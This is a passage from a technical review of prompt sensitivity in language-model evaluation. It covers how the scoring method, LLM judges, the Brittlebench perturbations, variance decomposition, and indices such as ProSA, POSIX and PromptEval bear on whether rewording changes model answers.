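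The last two columns of the table give the entropy of the answers when the researchers shuffled the options. Entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits its answers evenly between two.

| Model | First letter and written answer differ | MMLU, first letter | MMLU, written | Entropy, first letter | Entropy, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
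| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Scoring the written answers instead of the first letter lowered the entropy by about 35% for the three Llama and Gemma models. It made no difference for Mistral, which usually started its answers with a letter. First-letter scoring therefore inflated the instability of the other three models, but most of that instability was still present in their written answers. For the two models with the highest mismatch, the written answers also showed less preference for particular letters than first-letter answers corrected with PriDe.

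These models are old, but the fault persists in current software. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the multiple-choice question instead. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scorer still computed a forecast from their relative probabilities. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted correct answers no better than chance.

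The researchers then began the reply for the model with "Out of 100 such readers, about". With this opening, the permitted numbers usually held most of the probability in all nine models tested, and the Qwen3 forecasts became somewhat better than chance. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the combined probability of the permitted answers before trusting a score. In a perturbation study, this check would reveal a rewording that had changed only the first word of the reply. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the score is bad. In another of their tests, two words with almost no probability still separated right answers from wrong ones well. The check is impossible for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

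### Replacing the usual scoring with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested the objection on seven models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They scored the models first with each benchmark's usual method, where one was available, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The model could therefore answer most of the questions under every template, and the very low scores came from the scoring method.

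Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from any two templates. Both columns use the same models.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
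| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover only the four open models, because log-likelihood scoring needs access to probabilities. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models lowers the correlation to 0.8, so 0.50 on GPQA still indicates a lot of reshuffling. Adding the three commercial models raises the GPQA correlation to 0.90, but this is little evidence that the original four keep their order, since models that differ greatly in ability rarely change places.

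Log-likelihood scoring, the usual method for multiple-choice questions, was also a weak baseline. Five of the 12 templates told the model to write words such as "The answer is" before its choice, and four numbered the options instead of lettering them. A scorer adapted to each template might have done much better. The comparison also changes more than the marking, because log-likelihood scoring doesn't require the model to write a reply, while the judge marks a full one. Only the results on NarrativeQA and MATH compare two ways of marking written answers.

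On MATH, the usual scoring program gave rankings as stable as the language-model judge's. The program simplifies formulas and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts the same answer in different notation. Scoring rules inflate measured sensitivity when they reject correct answers, and better rules can fix that without a language model.

Hua and colleagues also tested two earlier models, to find out whether the problem had disappeared in newer ones. Scoring Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the instability that earlier studies found in models of that generation may therefore have come from the scoring.

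### Changed answers under steady averages

Hua and colleagues' human check shows how often individual verdicts changed while these averages stayed steady. For each benchmark, they took one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and three students marked every reply as right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
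| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on GPQA, nearly half of the questions got both right and wrong answers. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's average hardly moved, the verdict changed on 7 of the 50 questions. Gains and losses must have largely cancelled out, as in the earlier example of two prompts with the same score.

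The 48% of GPQA questions with mixed verdicts is also not a flip rate between two prompts, because one odd reply in twelve is enough for a question to count. The paper's agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa (κ), makes it possible to estimate the flip rate. Kappa is 1 when the templates agree on every question and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the share of questions on which two randomly chosen templates disagree is

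(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of all replies that are correct. The second factor can't exceed one half. With κ = 0.67 on GPQA, two templates therefore disagree on at most about 16% of questions. For all six benchmarks together, κ is 0.81 and the limit is about 9%. These figures exclude moves from one wrong answer to another.

The human check thus supports the claim about average scores but not the broader suggestion that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact. People choosing between models can largely rely on the averages, at least on the easier benchmarks, but there is still a real chance that a different wording would have changed any given answer.

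### Whether judges are stable

Using a judge may replace one scoring error with another if judges are also sensitive to wording. In reply to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested for this sensitivity in *JudgeSense*. They gave 880 items to 25 judges under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the same prompt, and subtracted agreement across wordings from agreement between repeats.

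| Judge's task | Permitted answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The wide scale explains much of the first result. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. They had decided that a loss below 2 points would not matter in practice. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, only the losses for summaries and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions asked for exactly the same judgement, so part of the loss could come from small differences in meaning.

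These losses don't translate directly into errors in Hua and colleagues' study. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, which is easier than any of the four tasks in the table. They also used the same judging instruction for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so an unusually strict wording would tend to lower all 12 scores together and have little effect on the differences between them.

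A more relevant danger is a judge that reacts to the form of the reply. Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with the students, with a kappa of 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more with each other. Their results show one sign of trouble. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own replies on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the choice of judge made almost no difference.

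Judges have a harder task when they assess agents. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that scored planned tool calls by fixed rules. The judges' instructions included a default score. On hard tasks without a reference plan, changing that default from 1 to 0.5 raised average agreement with the program by 0.4 to 5.6 points. The gains were largest on plans by the weakest models.

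In a separate test, asking one judge for a structured score on each criterion instead of a free-form assessment raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and model, the same change raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Both changes alter what the marking instructions ask for, so they resemble a new task definition more than a paraphrase. Letting a judge reason step by step changed agreement by at most 0.3 points.

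Two smaller tests gave different results on how much the judging prompt matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though the test used only ten questions and two judges. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed the required output format and told a judge to reason before its verdict. The judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%), while different judges agreed on 77–90%, so for that task the choice of judge mattered more than the change of prompt.

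### Which earlier results this weakens

The objection is strongest against studies that read probabilities under very different layouts. It applies to part of the evidence from FormatSpread, and to the gaps of 20 points or more that Biderman and colleagues found between two layouts. Those scores varied, but they don't show that the models' written answers would have varied as much. Mizrahi and colleagues' most striking cases, such as the effect of swapping a comma for a colon, also need a check of the written replies before anyone treats them as changes in ability.

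Evidence that models prefer certain letters is weaker when it comes from first-letter probabilities, as in much of the work on open models. Some evidence remains, because Wang and colleagues found that written answers also changed when the options were reordered. Opinion surveys are especially vulnerable to this scoring problem, since a chat model may be about to refuse a sensitive question when the scorer records an opinion. *My Answer is C* lists Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' survey study among those that read the first letter.

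Among the agent results, those on GAIA are more sensitive to marking than those on τ-bench, because GAIA requires a nearly exact match to a short answer, while success on τ-bench depends largely on the final state of a database. This may partly explain why rewording reduced agents' accuracy more on GAIA, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

Marking has little effect on the experiments with competing task definitions. If a model labels a picket "included" under one definition and "excluded" under another, its answer has changed, not just its wording. The same is true of written answers that switch from one option to another after the options are shuffled, provided they switch more often than when the prompt stays the same.

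Whether a format error counts as a real failure depends on how people will use the model. A person reading the malformed JSON in Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment would lose little, but a program that accepts only valid JSON would reject it. For that use, strict pattern matching is the correct test, and a lenient judge would miss the failure.

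## Statistical methods: separating wording from difficulty and chance

Accurate marking removes some false instability, but correctly marked answers still vary. Some items are harder than others, some wordings suit a model better, models differ in ability, and a model may answer the same prompt differently when it is run again. A single accuracy figure combines these effects. Researchers can separate them with variance formulas, indices and significance tests, though the effect of wording is hard to isolate without running each prompt more than once.

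### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers four items once under each of four wordings. In the table, 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Item C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Item D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

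The model gives 9 correct answers out of 16, so the variance of the entries is 9/16 × 7/16, or 0.246. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues split this variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)],

where Y is an entry in the table, D is the item and P is the wording. The first part, the item variance, measures how much the items' average scores differ. Those averages are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which gives 0.137. The second part, the prompt variance, is the average variation within an item. It is 0 for items A and D, 0.1875 for B and 0.25 for C, which averages 0.109. The prompt share is therefore 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

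The prompt share can be high even when no wording is much better than the others. The four scores in the bottom row have a variance of only 0.012, about a tenth of the prompt variance. Most of the remaining prompt variance comes from changes that cancel out in these scores. The model gets B right and C wrong under wordings 2 and 3, and does the reverse under wording 4.

The table also can't show whether the wording caused the changes. If the model had an even chance of getting item C right on every run, whatever the wording, two correct answers out of four would be the most likely result. Romanou and colleagues' fuller formula adds R, the run:

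Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)].

The three terms measure difficulty, wording and chance differences between identical runs. Estimating the chance term requires at least two runs of each prompt. A study of several models can add the model as a source of variation.

### What repeat runs add

The chance term can be estimated as half the repeat floor. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p), and two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

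Suppose a second run of all 16 combinations in the table changes two results. The repeat floor is then 12.5%, and the chance variance is 0.0625. With four wordings, the prompt variance of 0.109 includes three-quarters of the chance variance, or 0.047. Subtracting this leaves 0.0625, so the prompt share falls from 44% to about 25%.

Repeat runs also make flip rates easier to interpret. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a correct answer to one item under two wordings. The chance that the two results differ, minus the average chance that two runs of the same prompt differ, is

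[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)².

A small excess over the repeat floor can reflect a sizeable effect because the shift in probability is squared, so a fall from 70% to 50% in the probability of choosing an option adds only 4 points to the flip rate. In Ok and colleagues' test of option order, GPT-6-luna's flip rate was 4.2 points above its repeat floor. If each answer varied between two options, and the repeats were equally variable in both orders, that excess would correspond to a typical shift of about 20 points in the probability of choosing one of them.

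### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies the two-part formula to 15 perturbations of four kinds:

- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
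- Paraphrases: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording.

The main experiments used eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original prompts and the points it lost under the worst perturbation of each kind. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
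| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

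Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, while the effects of padding and added context varied widely. The comparisons between models are imprecise because there were only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for the word-level loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. Three other small models, tested on fewer benchmarks and perturbations, showed broadly similar patterns.

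The paper's headline drop of about 21% is for Llama 3.1 8B when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. The first version of the paper reportedly gave 12% as the largest drop. The size of the largest drop depends on which conditions are tested. Qwen3 8B lost 27.3 points when quotation marks surrounded a prompt that included solved examples, and up to about 45 points on MMLU under two combined perturbations.

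Some of these losses may come from how the replies were formatted, because the scoring program accepts an answer only inside a particular tag. With solved examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below what guessing would give, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read.

The largest losses were on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, and a variable name with a space in the middle stops a program from running. Splitting a name that the program has to use arguably changes the task, unlike splitting a word in a history question, which doesn't change the correct answer.

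Romanou and colleagues checked whether the altered questions kept their meaning only for the multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to do damage. It found five that had lost something essential, for example because the change had split the phrase "greater than". The often-quoted preservation rate of 99.8% comes from this check. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Experts also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

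By default, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typos, which makes the text messier than what most people type. The word-level losses are therefore better evidence about the effects of damaged text than about the effects of ordinary typos.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but this figure also lacks a baseline. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how often close pairs, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B (1.7 points apart on the original prompts), would have swapped places even if the prompt had stayed the same.

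### How to read Brittlebench's prompt share

The prompt share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because the researchers ran each prompt once, they treat these figures as upper bounds on the effect of wording. If a model guessed at random on every item, almost all its variance would be counted as prompt variance, because no item would be reliably easier than another.

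This complicates the suggestion by Romanou and colleagues that many models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, leaving robustness as the main difference between them. Prompt variance made up more than half of the variance on these benchmarks. But GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the weaker models may have been guessing on many of them.

A large share can also accompany a very small total, as these two invented models show. Each answers 100 items under many wordings.

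| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items always right | 98 | 25 |
| Items always wrong | 0 | 25 |
| Items right under half of the wordings | 2 | 50 |
| Average accuracy | 99% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Prompt variance | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Prompt share | 51% | 50% |

The shares are almost equal, although wording affects 25 times as many of Y's items. A user would learn more from the prompt variance than from the share. The share also depends on which perturbations the researcher includes, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set would automatically raise it.

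GPT-5's results need particular caution because it ran with minimal reasoning. Its baseline accuracy was lower than that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, so its losses may not resemble those at its normal settings. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily eliminate the losses. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

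### A study with 100 repeats

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran enough repeats to measure chance directly. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 replies from each model to each prompt. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They modelled the score of a reply as

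Y = μ + α + β + (αβ) + ε,

where μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the prompt, (αβ) is the extra effect of a particular model with a particular prompt, and ε is the variation between identical runs.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
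| Chance between runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% reflects differences in what the prompts requested, not rewording of the same request. Four of the ten prompts made minor changes to the baseline (new phrasing, a formatting rule, a new order and random errors), and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. The prompts that raised originality told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, or told it to think across domains or avoid generic ideas. A model that follows instructions ought to respond to these changes. None of the prompts asked for more ideas, which probably explains why they had so little effect on the number of ideas.

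The share of variation due to chance depends on what the researchers score. A reply's originality is the average over all its ideas, about 48 in a typical reply, so much of the variation between ideas cancels out. The number of ideas is a single count per reply, so it has no such averaging to reduce chance variation. With only one reply per prompt, researchers could easily mistake a reply that was long by chance for an effect of the prompt.

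A model's replies can vary between runs even when its temperature is set to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word each time. Haase and colleagues point out that the hardware processes many calculations in parallel, and tiny numerical differences can change the reply. A researcher who relies on deterministic answers should therefore rerun at least a sample.

### Indices for individual items

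ProSA, a framework by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measures how much the result for a single item depends on the prompt. For each item it compares every pair of prompts:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of prompts and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of S over all items is the PromptSensiScore. In the four-by-four table, three of the six pairs disagree on item B and four on item C, so the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 0)/4, or 0.29. If someone picked an item and two wordings at random, there would be a 29% chance that the model got it right under only one of them.

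For right-or-wrong answers, this score is the prompt variance multiplied by 2n/(n − 1), so it contains the same information, including any chance variation between runs. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust if its score is below 0.1. They tested eight open models with 12 prompts per item, some of which added a role, an emotional appeal or an output requirement. Robustness varied by task. Qwen1.5-14B was stable on common-sense questions but was the most sensitive model on competition mathematics. Adding the first solved example generally reduced sensitivity more than adding further ones.

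The PromptSensiScore can't detect a move from one wrong answer to another. The sensitivity index that Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed for labelling tasks can, because it uses the labels themselves:

S(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C,

where p(y | x) is the share of rewordings under which text x gets label y, and C is the number of possible labels. It is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if the labels are evenly divided among all the possibilities. If the four-by-four table came from a yes-or-no task, the four values would be 0, 0.81, 1 and 0, an average of 0.45. The same answers give a PromptSensiScore of 0.29, so a threshold for one index can't serve for the other.

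Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with consistency, which compares two texts that have the same correct label:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|.

Suppose "yes" is correct for both items B and C, and the model says "yes" under 75% of wordings for one and 50% for the other. The consistency is 1 minus the difference between these shares, or 0.75. High consistency is not always good. A model that gives every text the same label scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores close to 1 over many rewordings.

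Sensitivity can be measured without knowing the correct answers, so a developer can use it to find problem cases before paying for human labels. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort questions by the type of answer they require, and the ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" After they added a sentence to the prompt stating that questions about dates belong to the class "Number", average sensitivity for the ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and correct labels over 30 rewordings rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

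The rule was tested on the same ten questions that suggested it, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. But the case shows that apparent sensitivity to wording can come from a gap in the task definition. Longer definitions don't always help. On one three-label task, describing every category cut Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.01 and improved its labels. But for Llama 3 on a task with 14 categories, it raised sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.74.

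### Changes in the probability of a reply

A model may give the same answer to two prompts while being much less sure of it under one of them. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, designed an index that captures this. For N equivalent prompts it is

ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|,

where yⱼ is the model's reply to prompt xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the length of that reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets of prompts in a dataset.

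Suppose a model answers "yes" to two prompts, with a probability of 90% under the first and 60% under the second. Both terms equal log(0.9/0.6), so ψ is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. If the second prompt instead leads the model to answer "no", with a probability of 60%, the terms are log(0.9/0.4) for "yes" and log(0.6/0.1) for "no", and their average, ψ, rises to 1.30. Comparing a prompt with itself always gives log(1), or zero, whereas a flip rate can be above zero for a repeated prompt because the model may sample a different reply.

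Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, changing the template had by far the largest effect. Llama 3 8B scored 1.11 for templates and 0.11 for paraphrases, so the probability of a typical token changed by a factor of about 3 across templates and 1.1 across paraphrases. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for most models. Training a model as a chat assistant did not reliably lower the index. For paraphrased open-ended requests, it was 0.25 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.66 for the chat version.

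POSIX shares a weakness with log-likelihood scoring. If one template leads a model to write "B" and another "The answer is B", each reply may be improbable under the other template, making the index high even though the choice is the same. Chatterjee and colleagues recognise that equivalent replies can have very different probabilities. These differences may explain part of the large effect of templates on MMLU. The index also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

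### Testing for a change in written replies

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a significance test that needs neither probabilities nor correct answers. It compares several replies to each prompt, since single replies can differ by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out the corrected procedure:

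1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can compute how similar any two replies are.
3. Compute the similarities between pairs of original replies, and between each original reply and each altered one. Measure how far the two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool the 2k replies, divide them at random into two new groups and repeat the measurement. Do this many times.
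5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of divisions).

The 2024 version shuffled the similarity scores instead of the replies. This is not valid and can give a misleading p-value, because scores that share a reply are related. With five replies to each prompt, there are 10 pairs of original replies and 25 mixed pairs, so 35 scores come from only ten replies. One odd reply to the original prompt affects nine of the scores.

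A low p-value shows that the replies changed, but the change may not matter, since a large enough sample can reveal a trivial difference. The procedure therefore also reports the size of the difference. A high p-value doesn't show that the prompts are equivalent, because the sample may be too small or the similarity measure may miss the relevant change. A researcher who tests hundreds of prompts also has to correct for the false alarms that so many tests produce.

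### Estimating many scores from few runs

Running 100 templates on a whole benchmark costs 100 times as much as running one. PromptEval, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, avoids most of this cost by running a small sample of the combinations of template and item and predicting the rest. It borrows a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)]),

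where θᵢ is the quality of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j. A template with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. Raising the template's quality to 2 increases these chances to 88% and 50%.

PromptEval spreads the runs evenly over templates and items, then estimates all the qualities and difficulties together. In more advanced versions, features of the template, such as line breaks and colons, help to predict its quality. The estimated score of a template combines its real results on the items it ran with predicted probabilities for the others:

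estimated score = (observed correct answers + sum of predicted probabilities) / number of items.

The advantage is clearest when few model responses can be collected. If 100 templates share 200 responses, each template is tested on about two items, and its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The formula accounts for how hard those items were. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about twice as many responses as evaluating one template on the full benchmark takes. The median needed the fewest responses, and the extremes needed more. The paper suggests the 5th percentile as a guide to what an inexperienced user might get and the 95th for an expert prompt writer, though both describe only the templates in the pool.

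They also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Across all of MMLU, scores varied relatively little, and Llama 3 70B always came first. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Much of that gap could be chance, because the gap grows with the number of templates and a subject has only about 250 items on average. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly on a fifth of those items, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would differ by about 7 points on average.

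PromptEval's basic formula leaves out any interaction between template and item, so it assumes that a better template is better on every item. Errors from this assumption may largely cancel in an average score, but PromptEval is poor at predicting which answers will flip. The proof that its estimates approach the true distribution also assumes that the formula is correct.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 100 instructions for GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge comparing four models of similar ability. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the instructions. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores from about 2% of the possible judgements, much more accurately than raw averages did.

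### Choosing the best prompt

Developers often test several prompts on a small sample and keep the one that scores best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, studied how much the best prompt depends on the sample. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 20 for MMLU, and ran them on three small open models. For each sample size, they drew five random sets of items and ranked the prompts on each set. The table shows the results for sets of 200 items.

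| Model and benchmark | Average rank correlation | Pairs of sets with the same best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% |

The rankings were often similar overall, but the top prompt usually changed. Bad prompts were consistently bad, while the good ones scored too closely to tell apart. These changes came from varying the items, not from chance differences between identical runs, because the models always chose the most probable next word.

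Du and colleagues propose selecting the prompt with the highest value of

average score − z × σ/√K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's score over K sets of items and z, which they set to 1, controls the penalty for variation. They report that this is more reliable than choosing the highest average when results are noisy. The evidence is weak. In 18 comparisons on held-out sets, the rule did better in six, worse in four and the same in eight.

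More items would help more than a different selection rule. Suppose two prompts give different results on 10% of items. On 200 shared items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real advantage of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 4,000 items.

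## Why equivalent prompts give different answers: theory, internal measurements and training experiments

The studies described so far measure how often answers change. Fewer researchers have investigated why they change. Some examine the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the reply, while others test ways to remove the instability. Most use small open models, because the work requires access to a model's internals or the ability to retrain it.

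Three explanations compete, and a little arithmetic shows how they differ. Take a question on which a model prefers option A to option B. Its lead is the logarithm of A's probability minus the logarithm of B's. A new template shifts this difference, and the answer changes to B if

lead + shift < 0.

If A has a probability of 55% and B has 45%, A's lead in log-odds is 0.20, so a shift of −0.3 changes the answer to B. If A has 95% and B has 5%, the lead is 2.94, and the answer stays A after the same shift.

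- Near-ties: any rewording causes small shifts, and answers change wherever the lead was small to begin with.
- Learned format habits: training has linked certain layouts to certain answers or forms of reply, so a template shifts many questions in the same direction.
- Unfamiliar wording: a model makes less use of what it knows when a text looks unlike its training data, so the lead itself shrinks.

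Ok and colleagues found that order-sensitive questions tend to have two closely matched options, which supports the near-tie explanation. But this finding does not explain why a new template causes any shift.

### A limit on how far an answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a language model as a mathematical function. The model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through a stack of layers. The state at the end of the prompt determines the probability of each possible next word. Unlike words, hidden states vary continuously, so calculus applies to them.

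Let h₀ and h₁ be the states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let y be the correct answer. The argument has three steps:

1. Near a given point, a straight line approximates the function (a first-order Taylor expansion): log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀). Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes.
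2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states.
3. If that product is close to zero, the two prompts must give the answer almost the same probability. A model could therefore guarantee stable answers by bringing equivalent prompts close together.

Liu and Chu measured the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose through the layers, as it did in the other models. By contrast, in an image classifier that they trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language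 models spread equivalent prompts apart, which allows different answers.

A high limit allows a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs. If the gradient's length is 0.05 and the states are 70 apart, the limit is 3.5, enough for the probability to change by a factor of 33. But if the states differ in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the estimated change is zero. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, so at 70 the real change could exceed the limit.

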